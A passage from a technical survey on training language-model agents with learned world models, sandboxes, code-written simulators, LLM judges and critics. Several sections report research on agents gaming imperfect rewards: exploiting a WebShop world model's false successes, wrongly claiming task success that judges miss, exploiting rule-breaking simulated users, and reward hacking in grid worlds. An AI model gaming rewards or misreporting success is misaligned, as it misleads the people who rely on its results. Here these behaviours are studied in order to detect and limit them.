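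1. The agent gives a user a fourth device, and the system reports success.
2. One workflow detects that the user has more than three devices and lowers the user's security clearance by one level.
3. Another workflow detects the lower clearance and takes away every device that requires a higher one.

The agent sees only the message from step 1. In another example, an update request produced 88 entries in the database change log, across four tables.

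Gupta and colleagues gave agents 50 tasks with an average of 13 steps. In one version, the agents saw only the system's direct replies. In the other, they also saw an audit log of every database change. The table shows how often they completed a task without breaking any of its constraints:

| Agent | Direct replies only | With the audit log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 16% |
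| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 14% |

Every agent did better with the log, so hidden changes probably caused many of the failures. But even with the log, the best agent failed 35 of the 50 tasks, so hidden changes can't explain every failure. These were leading models in late 2025, and current ones may do better.

In a separate test, the models had to predict the log entries an action would produce. All scored below 30% and almost never predicted the complete set of changes, but none had trained on this system. Its workflows follow fixed rules, so a world model trained on enough logs could probably learn them. Gupta and colleagues recommend learning them, and suggest that agents take trial actions to find out what triggers a workflow. However, many companies restrict access to their audit logs or find them too slow and expensive to keep.

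When an agent works with a human user, the hidden state includes what that person wants, knows and will put up with. Developers often have a language model play the user instead. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such models with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models gave more information at the start and objected less when the conversation went wrong. An agent that trains with simulated users therefore gets less practice at asking for missing details or calming an annoyed customer.

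An agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the user, varying by up to nine percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026). Compared with tests with people in four countries, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least representative of speakers of African American Vernacular English or Indian English.

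Hidden state also makes it harder to check an imagined episode by repeating it for real, because the developer must first restore the starting state. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, trained a phone agent on cloud-hosted Android devices. A full reset took several minutes, so after most episodes they only returned the phone to its home screen. Files and clipboard contents could carry over to the next task, and resetting the phone could not remove a post from social media.

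### Rewards from a judge

A game provides a score, which Dreamer's world model learns to predict. Most web tasks have no score, so another language model reads the episode and judges whether the agent succeeded. Beechey and colleagues' judge agreed with human verdicts on about 90% of 296 phone tasks, but that average can hide errors that a policy will learn to exploit.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges tend to accept screens that merely resemble the right one, overlook unfinished parts of a task, and miss conditions such as "cheapest" or "nearest". *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could detect agents that wrongly claimed success on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench. No judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored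 0.83.

A judge may also become less reliable as the agent improves. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares three judges' verdicts on software fixes from 35 coding agents with the results of real tests. After accounting for differences between tasks, the judges accepted failed fixes from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. This may be because a strong agent's failures look more like successes. The paper compares different agents, so it doesn't show what happens to one agent during training, but a developer who tests a judge only on the untrained agent could miss the problem.

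Simulated users can make a task too easy even when the final result is graded correctly. In tests for *ARGUS* (2026), 48% to 61% of successes with ordinary simulated users came from conversations in which the user broke the rules of the simulation, for example by revealing key information too early or giving in when the agent struggled. A more controlled simulator reduced this to 34%. The paper warns that an agent in training could learn to exploit such users, but doesn't test this.

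Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, measured what happens during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, either in the real WebShop or in the WebShop world model from *From Word to World*, which also predicts whether each episode succeeds. This prediction served as the reward. The table shows success on 200 test tasks in the real shop:

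| Training | 30 updates | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shop | 37.0% | 52.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| World model | 29.5% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Real shop for 30 updates, then an even mix | 37.0% | 55.5% | 59.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |

Mao and colleagues then replayed simulated episodes in the real shop. After 30 updates in the world model, 37 of 1,024 episodes succeeded in simulation but failed on replay. After 75 updates, the number was 131. The number that failed in simulation but succeeded on replay stayed between 8 and 12. The simulated success rate was therefore about three percentage points too high after 30 updates and 12 points too high after 75.

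This is model exploitation, and it happened around when real success fell from 48.5% to 41.5%. The agent later recovered, so the errors seem to have slowed its learning without stopping it. Scores in the other rows also shift by several points between checkpoints, so part of the fall may be due to chance.

Developers need to compare simulated and real success repeatedly during training to see whether the gap between them is growing. A large gap alone isn't enough to show that the agent is exploiting the simulator. In the form-filling tests by Hashmi and colleagues, the gap was still 35 points after training in the simulator, but it had narrowed from 49.

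#### How one false success changes the update

GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts of equal length at a shopping task and only the first succeeds. If the world model also counts the second as a success, the advantages change as follows:

| Attempt | Correct rewards | One false success |
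|---|---|---|
| First (succeeds) | +2.65 | +1.73 |
| Second (fails) | −0.38 | +1.73 |
| Each of the other six (fail) | −0.38 | −0.58 |

The update now reinforces the failed purchase as strongly as the correct one. But if the world model wrongly counts all eight attempts in a group as successes, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. A judge's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its errors do. Across nine checkpoints, 434 groups contained at least one error, and correcting the rewards changed the advantages in 422 of them.

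In WebShop, false successes hurt the agent's performance more than false failures did. Mao and colleagues started each run from the same agent and corrected different errors in half of the groups. The agent reached 60.5% when they corrected only false successes, 52.5% when they corrected only false failures, 55.0% when they corrected both, and 45.0% when they corrected neither. It is hard to see why correcting both would be worse than correcting only false successes, and with 200 test tasks the difference could be due to chance.

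Mao and colleagues also developed a way to choose which groups to check. A classifier estimates the probability that the actions in each simulated episode would succeed in the real shop. A program uses these probabilities to estimate how much a check would change each group's advantages, and of every 16 groups, the four with the largest estimated changes are replayed in the real shop. After initial training in the world model, this method raised success on 500 further tasks to 62.0%, compared with 55.0% for random checks and 58.2% for checking the groups with the most likely errors. With training from scratch, the average gain over random checks was only three points.

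Such checks are possible because WebShop can replay any purchase without consequences. On a live shop, each check could place a real order.

### Critics for language-model agents

Dreamer can stop after 15 imagined steps because its critic estimates the reward still to come. GRPO has no critic, and in its usual form it scores only the finished episode. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports that an agent trained this way solved 76.7% of ALFWorld tasks that need at most four steps, but 53.5% of those that need more than seven. Longer tasks are also harder, so credit assignment is only part of the explanation. But GRPO treats two failed attempts at a task alike, even if one completed most of it and the other achieved nothing.

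Researchers can reward partial progress without a critic. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* divides episodes at milestones and assigns credit within each part. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) reward progress along one reference solution per task. Their agent improved on very hard maths problems, where rewarding only the final answer produced no progress.

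*KLong* (2026) comes closest to using short rollouts for long tasks. Some of its tasks take more than 12 hours, so it stops attempts at a time limit, which it raises in stages. A judge then scores the unfinished code against a detailed rubric. This score replaces the critic's estimate, but it measures what the agent has done so far, not how likely the agent is to finish. Scoring this way also requires a task whose partial results a rubric can grade, unlike an order, which may be worth nothing when half completed.

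Several recent methods train a critic. *Turn-PPO* (2025) has the critic estimate value once per turn instead of after each of the many tokens a language model writes in that turn. *VETTA* (2026) estimates value both per turn and per token, using a smaller version of the agent's own language model to save computation. *FOCUS* (2026) checks the critic by continuing some episodes several times from the same point, and chooses the points that should improve the estimates most. On long tasks, it outperformed methods without a critic.

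A critic that helps to assign credit within complete episodes may still be too inaccurate for short rollouts. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes a calculation that shows why. If eₜ is the critic's error at turn t, and the rollout ends after turn T, the average error in the credit for turn t is

−eₜ + (1 − λ)(eₜ₊₁ + λeₜ₊₂ + … + λᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹e_T) + λᵀ⁻ᵗe_T₊₁

The first term is the same for every action the agent could take at that turn, so it doesn't change which action looks best. The last term is the critic's error about everything after the rollout. It is zero if the task has ended, as the paper's guarantee of improvement assumes, but it remains if the rollout stops early. For the first turn of a five-turn rollout with λ = 0.95, this error has a weight of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, compared with 0.49 in Dreamer's 15-step rollouts.

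Beechey and colleagues tested this use of a critic on real phones. When a crash cut an episode short, they either used the critic's estimate of the remaining reward or assumed the remaining reward was zero. Assuming zero led to faster learning and a higher final success rate, although it is usually too pessimistic. Their system therefore waits for complete episodes before updating the agent. In another test, a randomly initialised critic ruined the policy almost immediately. Training the critic alone for the first 30 rounds prevented this, as did starting all its estimates at 0.1.

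This result comes from eight tasks of at most 32 steps, and even after those 30 rounds the critic had trained on only about 7,700 real steps, whereas DreamerV2's critic learned from hundreds of billions of imagined states. A critic for web agents might become accurate enough if it also trained in a world model, but it would then learn the model's errors too. These experiments don't combine a critic with short imagined rollouts, so it is still unknown whether Dreamer's solution would work for long web tasks.

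### When the policy leaves the recorded data

DreamerV3 chose among 25 actions in Minecraft, so its recordings soon contained many examples of each. The ServiceNow agents choose among 108 tools and fill in many of the details as free text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million possible two-word search queries. Many queries return similar results, so a world model doesn't need examples of all of them, but it has to correctly predict which differences matter. In WebShop, changing one word can remove the right product from the results.

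The agent's actions also change as it learns. Dreamer keeps retraining its model on new episodes, but the WebShop world model in Mao and colleagues' experiments was trained on data from GPT-4o and stayed fixed. The rise in false successes therefore has two possible explanations, which the counts don't separate: the agent may have reached pages that the model predicted badly, or it may have learned which purchases the model wrongly approved on familiar pages.

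Continued access to the real environment helped in either case. In the mixed schedule in the table, the agent trained in the real shop for 30 updates, after which a random half of the groups continued to practise there. It reached 68.5% and used 40% fewer real groups than the agent that trained only in the real shop. An agent that trained in the real shop for 75 updates and then switched entirely to the world model reached only 58.5%. The same random mix without the initial real training reached 61.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, but together they suggest that an agent needs real practice both before and during simulated practice. Ding and colleagues also needed real episodes in DynaWeb, but took them from old recordings, which can't show what happens when a changing policy takes new actions.

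Mao and colleagues used real episodes to correct the agent, while Lin and colleagues used them to correct the predictor. A web agent could do both, but each new episode has to come from a site where the agent's mistakes are acceptable.

### Which problems better models could solve

Researchers disagree about how many of these problems will disappear with scale. Xiao and colleagues found that WebWorld improved consistently from 8 to 32 billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off. The survey by Li and colleagues estimates that simple text games need about 10,000 recorded episodes and open-ended web tasks about a million, so modelling the web looks possible but would take a lot of data. A simulator may not need to be very accurate, since agents trained in Simia and *Qwen-AgentWorld* sometimes did better than agents that practised in real environments.

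*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes a theoretical obstacle. It calls a model exploitable if some policy π is better than another policy π′ in reality but worse in the model. The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable, except in trivial cases or when the model ranks all policies correctly. This holds even among near-optimal policies.

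The paper then asks how far ahead an agent can plan before such a disagreement becomes serious. Let δ be the model's largest error for any state and action, measured by total variation distance, and let each reward lie between 0 and 1. If a developer accepts disagreements worth up to one full reward, the longest safe planning horizon is

H = 1 + 1/√δ

where the planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ). A model with a largest error of 1% is safe for 11 steps, and planning over 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%. On the web, the largest error is probably close to 1, because the model will be completely wrong about some actions, such as a search for something new. The guarantee then covers only two steps.

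This limit doesn't explain why the web is harder than Minecraft. DreamerV3 has a planning horizon of 333 steps, so the formula would require an error below 0.001% in every situation. Its world model's error is almost certainly much higher, yet the agent learns. The theorem shows that a misleading pair of policies exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. It also covers only environments with a finite number of fully visible states.

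*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion about imperfect rewards. In its small grid worlds, training raised the visible reward without improving a hidden measure of safe performance, and the paper calls this a structural consequence of training capable models on such rewards. Experiments by Mao and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues suggest a more moderate view, that exploitation may always be possible but regular checks against reality can limit the damage.

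Gupta and colleagues argue that longer contexts and better instruction-following won't be enough for office systems, and that agents must learn how each system responds. They object to relying on general ability, not to training on more data from the system itself. *EnvSimBench* (2026) offers a way to tell whether a language model fails because it lacks ability or because it lacks information about the system. The model receives the complete current state and the code behind each action, and must predict the result. Because no information is missing, errors show a weakness in the model. If a model does well on this test but fails in a real office system, the likely cause is hidden state or rules.

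Beechey and colleagues consider an environment like a phone far too complex for any agent to model completely. They conclude that the agent should learn in the real environment, where unexpected changes are part of its training. But an agent learning there can place orders or publish posts by accident, which imagined practice was meant to avoid.

More data would reduce some of these obstacles but not others. Hidden workflows follow rules, so a model can learn them from enough logs. More varied recordings should also produce more realistic simulated users and better critics. Judges can improve too, but they have to keep up with the agents they assess. Even a larger model would still have to guess stock levels, today's search results and a particular customer's wishes, so the agent has to look them up or ask.

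## Choosing between imagination, a real sandbox and written simulators

An agent can practise on real software without touching the live version. A developer can run a sandbox, which is an isolated copy that resets, or have a language model write a simulator as an ordinary program. Both compete with learned simulators, the text world models that produce imagined rollouts:

| | Learned simulator | Real sandbox | Simulator written as code |
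|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a step | A language-model call | Rent for a small virtual machine | Almost nothing once the program works |
| Fidelity | Plausible, but can invent facts | The software's real behaviour | Exact where the rules are right, and repeatably wrong elsewhere |
| Reset | Start again from any recorded history | Restart the copy, which can take minutes | Copy the program's state |
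| Risk | None outside the model | Small if the copy has no access to outside services | None outside the program |
| Reach | Anything a model can describe | Software the developer can install | Systems whose rules someone can write down |

### What one step costs

The price of a sandbox depends on how long the agent occupies it. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate that running 128 sandboxes for 240 hours, each with two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, costs $673 on spare cloud capacity that the provider can withdraw, $3,362 at ordinary cloud rates, and $7,078 from a commercial sandbox service, or about 2, 11 and 23 cents per sandbox-hour.

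The commands themselves are quick, averaging 0.28 seconds in Orchard. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) measured 0.22 seconds per step for coding agents in ordinary containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. But the agents took 250 to 280 seconds per task, and the final tests added about 15 seconds. On average, almost one command per task hit a 60-second limit. Even with those included, the real software probably accounted for only about a fifth of the agent's time, so a faster environment would not speed up training much.

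Dividing the time per task by the number of steps gives the time per step. The coding recordings in *Qwen-AgentWorld* average 24.7 turns, which gives about 11 seconds of sandbox time per step. For the web, Gu and colleagues' reactive agent took 70 to 90 seconds per task, and the Qwen team's web recordings average 10.2 turns, which gives about 8 seconds per step.

A learned simulator has to write its observations instead. The Qwen team's recordings contain about 1,500 tokens per turn for coding and 1,900 for the web. The table assumes that the simulator writes this much at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens:

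| | Coding | Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps in a sandbox | $0.07 to $0.73 | $0.05 to $0.50 |
| 1,000 steps in a learned simulator | $1.50 | $1.90 |
| Token price at which both cost the same | $0.05 to $0.49 per million | $0.03 to $0.26 per million |

These estimates are rough because they combine measurements from different agents. The token counts include the agent's own commands, which the simulator doesn't write, but leave out the tokens the simulator uses to reason and to read the history. The web figures also leave out the servers that host the copied sites. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) lets several environments share one runtime to reduce this kind of overhead.

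Still, a learned simulator is unlikely to be much cheaper than a sandbox that already works. It is also unlikely to be faster, since it would have to write more than 5,000 tokens per second to match Orchard's 0.28 seconds. The Qwen team wants its simulator to cover systems the team can't run and to control what the agent encounters, and it says explicitly that cost reduction is not the reason.

Dreamer's latent steps are far cheaper. DreamerV2's Atari run works out to about 540,000 imagined states per second on one GPU, including the time spent on learning. If a GPU costs $2 per hour, 1,000 of these steps cost about a ten-thousandth of a cent. The text simulator in the table costs more than a million times as much per step. A web action accomplishes more than a latent step, but even so, a text simulator can't rely on the number of steps the way Dreamer does.

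### Simulating only the expensive part

The sandbox estimates exclude the work of building containers. Coding tasks often need a separate container for each software project, with the right versions of its dependencies. According to *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), the containers for SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks, take up 6 terabytes. The paper's own sandbox uses one 1.1-gigabyte image for all tasks and lets the agent install what it needs, but many older projects don't build reliably.

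Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, avoid this problem by simulating only the actions that need a complete container:

1. A light sandbox carries out file operations, such as listing, searching and editing.
2. When the agent runs a program, a language model predicts the output, the error messages and the exit code.
3. When the agent submits its fix, a second language model writes a test report and then decides whether the fix passed.

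File operations stay real because they cost almost nothing and because an invented file could mislead the agent for the rest of the task.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B initially solved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Its score rose to 52.0% after it imitated episodes with simulated feedback, and to 55.0% after reinforcement learning in the simulator. Most of this gain came from imitation. The score reached 68.2% when the second language model chose the best of eight attempts.

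Unlike most simulators, this one gives both of its language models the correct fix, which stays hidden from the agent. This works for training on old bugs, where the fix is known. If the second model was also given the fix when selecting among the eight attempts, the 68.2% wouldn't carry over to new bugs.

### Games written as programs

A learned simulator predicts the result of each action separately, so it can contradict itself. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, have a language model write the rules of a game as a program instead. Their agent works as follows:

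1. Record five games played with random moves.
2. Give Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules and the recordings. Have it write Python functions that list the legal moves, calculate the next state, show each player what they can see, and award the score.
3. Turn every recorded move into a test. If the program fails one, send the error back to Gemini for a correction. Keep several versions of the program and continue from the promising ones.
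4. During play, run 1,000 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search in the program before each move.

In card games, the search also needs plausible hands for the opponent. Gemini therefore writes another function, which takes all the player's observations and generates a history that could have led to them. To test this function, the agent replays the history in the program and checks that it produces the same observations.

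Lehrach and colleagues compared this agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly from the same rules and recordings. They used ten games, including four they had invented so that Gemini couldn't know them from its training. The program-based agent beat Gemini in all five games where players see the full state of the game, and it played about as well there as a search that used the true rules. It matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games.

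The five games with hidden information were harder to write. The table shows the results when the recordings reveal the hidden information afterwards:

| Game | Calls to Gemini | Correct predictions on new games | Correct reconstructions of hidden history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Quadranto (invented) | 6 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Bargaining | 23 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Hand of War (invented) | 144 | 98.1% | 93.6% |
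| Gin rummy | 500 | 74.6% | 53.8% |

Gemini failed to capture gin rummy's multi-stage scoring phase even after 500 calls. The agent still did better than Gemini at the game, but Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's very weak play. When the recordings never revealed the hidden cards, only about 10% of the gin rummy reconstructions were correct.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage over direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that accuracy on random games doesn't guarantee that a program is good enough for planning. One reason is that random games can miss rare rules. If a rule applies to one random move in 1,000, tests that cover 200 moves will miss it 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). A good player may often reach positions where the rule applies, and tree search will favor them if the missing rule makes them look attractive. The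 tests should therefore include games played by the search itself.

Written simulators work best when the rules are short, complete and stable. Lehrach and colleagues' agent writes its program before play and doesn't update it afterwards. They leave games with free-form text or images to future work. An office system with thousands of business rules, like the one Gupta and colleagues tested, would be much harder to reconstruct than gin rummy. However, Lehrach and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and current models are much better at programming.

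### Building environments in bulk

Developers can also have language models write many practice environments. A simulated shop, for example, could keep its products and orders in a database, so that a purchase lowers the stock count and a program can check the order without a language model as judge. The environment doesn't have to copy any particular shop, because the agent only needs to learn skills that transfer.

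*Qwen-AgentWorld* lists more than 20 recent projects that generate environments as programs, for websites, phones, terminals and software development. One, Agent-World, covers nearly 2,000 environments, and another, SWE-Universe, aims to build millions from real software projects. The Qwen team considers such environments complementary to its simulator. Programmed environments give repeatable results and reliable rewards, but no program can contain everything a search engine might return.

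The number of environments is a poor measure of how much an agent will learn. Peng and colleagues trained an office assistant on only 200 synthetic tasks, and it solved 59.6% of the tasks in the benchmark Claw-Eval in at least one of three attempts. Their web agent, with 4 billion parameters, learned from about 400 recordings and 2,200 practice tasks. It succeeded on 74.1% of WebVoyager's tasks and outperformed the 235-billion-parameter model that had supplied the recordings. (DynaWeb reached 38.7% on WebVoyager with imagined training, but from a different starting model.)

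Results like these don't show how gains grow with the number of environments. To measure that, a developer could train copies of one agent on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total number of episodes each time. Otherwise, the agent with more environments would also get more practice.

### What is known about leading agents

The Qwen team has published unusually detailed evidence on learned simulators at a large AI laboratory. Even this work relied on real environments, because its data came from containers, phones, browsers and desktops, and from recordings made during the routine development of Qwen models.

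The simulator helped a strong agent less than a weak one. The fictional search worlds raised the 35-billion-parameter agent's WideSearch score by 16 points, but they raised a 397-billion-parameter agent's score by only 3.9 points, from 70.1 to 74.0.

The team also trained an agent to predict observations, without simulated practice. The smaller agent's score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified. When the agent predicted what would happen next in its Terminal-Bench reasoning, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. The baseline agent had no extra training, so some of the gain may come from additional practice at reasoning in general.

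These experiments used internal research versions of Qwen models. They show that learned simulators can improve capable agents, but they don't show whether Alibaba used such simulators to train the agents it released. Similarly, a company that doesn't mention a simulator may still use one alongside real sandboxes.

### Does planning need an explicit world model?

Some researchers think the next advances in AI depend on systems built to predict the results of actions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who left Meta to develop world models at his company AMI Labs, considers large language models a dead end. In a talk in Seoul, he said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He argued that predicting the next word works well for programming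 and mathematics, but that most of the physical world is much harder to predict. His argument therefore applies more to robots than to coding agents.

The opposing view goes back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can look at what is there and react. Many agents without an explicit world model have since learned to handle a wide range of tasks.

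Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such agents may have a model anyway. Their theorem considers goals made up of several subgoals in order, such as reaching one state and then another. It makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its rules never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees the full state.
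- The agent doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

An outsider can then work out how the environment behaves just by giving the agent goals and watching its choices. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the outsider's estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

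Suppose a button opens a door 80% of the time, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible. If the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, the estimate of how often the button works is within 0.19 of the true value, 0.8. With 101 subgoals, it is within 0.06.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Over 100 presses of the button, the door must open either at most k times or more than k times, and the agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent picks the likelier one. If it switches from one goal to the other when k is about 80, the probability that a press opens the door must be about 0.8.

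Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with this model. An agent that looked up the best action for every situation and goal in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem, and an outsider could extract a world model from its choices, but the agent would never simulate anything. Qian and colleagues' experiments also show a gap between having a world model and planning with it, since their agents had an exact simulator and mostly failed to benefit from it.

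The agent also has to be good at long sequences. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices may reveal nothing about the environment if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Richens and colleagues' theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments with hidden state. It also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem requires. In Richens and colleagues' experiments, which used a random environment with 20 states, the extracted model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

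But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent isn't competent across the goals it could reach, its behaviour can also fit a model that differs from the real environment. Today's web agents fail at many tasks, and websites change, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that these agents contain an accurate model of the web.

Both sides can draw support from the theorem. It suggests that an agent can't become fully general without learning how its environment works, but that it doesn't need a separate component to do so. As Zhu notes, researchers use "world model" for many things, and some include policies that model the environment implicitly. For a developer, the more practical choice is where the agent should practise.

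### A rule for choosing

Use real software when the agent can repeat its actions cheaply and safely, write a program when the rules are known, and use a learned simulator for what remains. For common types of task, this gives:

| Task | Where to practise | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Games and processes with complete written rules | A simulator written as code, with tree search | Rare rules and the positions that the search reaches |
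| Coding, terminals and databases | A real sandbox | Whether the software builds and resets reliably |
| Software projects that won't build | Real files with simulated program runs | Predicted test results against real ones, where possible |
| Finding information on the web | Real searches and pages | Whether the agent opens the sources it needs |
| Shops, forms and accounts | A sandbox or written copy, or a learned simulator if neither exists | Real success, repeatedly during training |
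| Rare errors and private systems | A learned simulator with instructions about the hidden state | Whether the skills transfer to a real system |
| Robots and video games | Latent imagination, with new real data as the policy improves | Real reward at different rollout lengths |

One agent may need several of these environments. A shopping agent could run real searches, practise filling its basket in a written simulator of the shop, and encounter unusual payment errors in a learned simulator. The Qwen team suggests training a router to choose between the world model and the real environment for each request.
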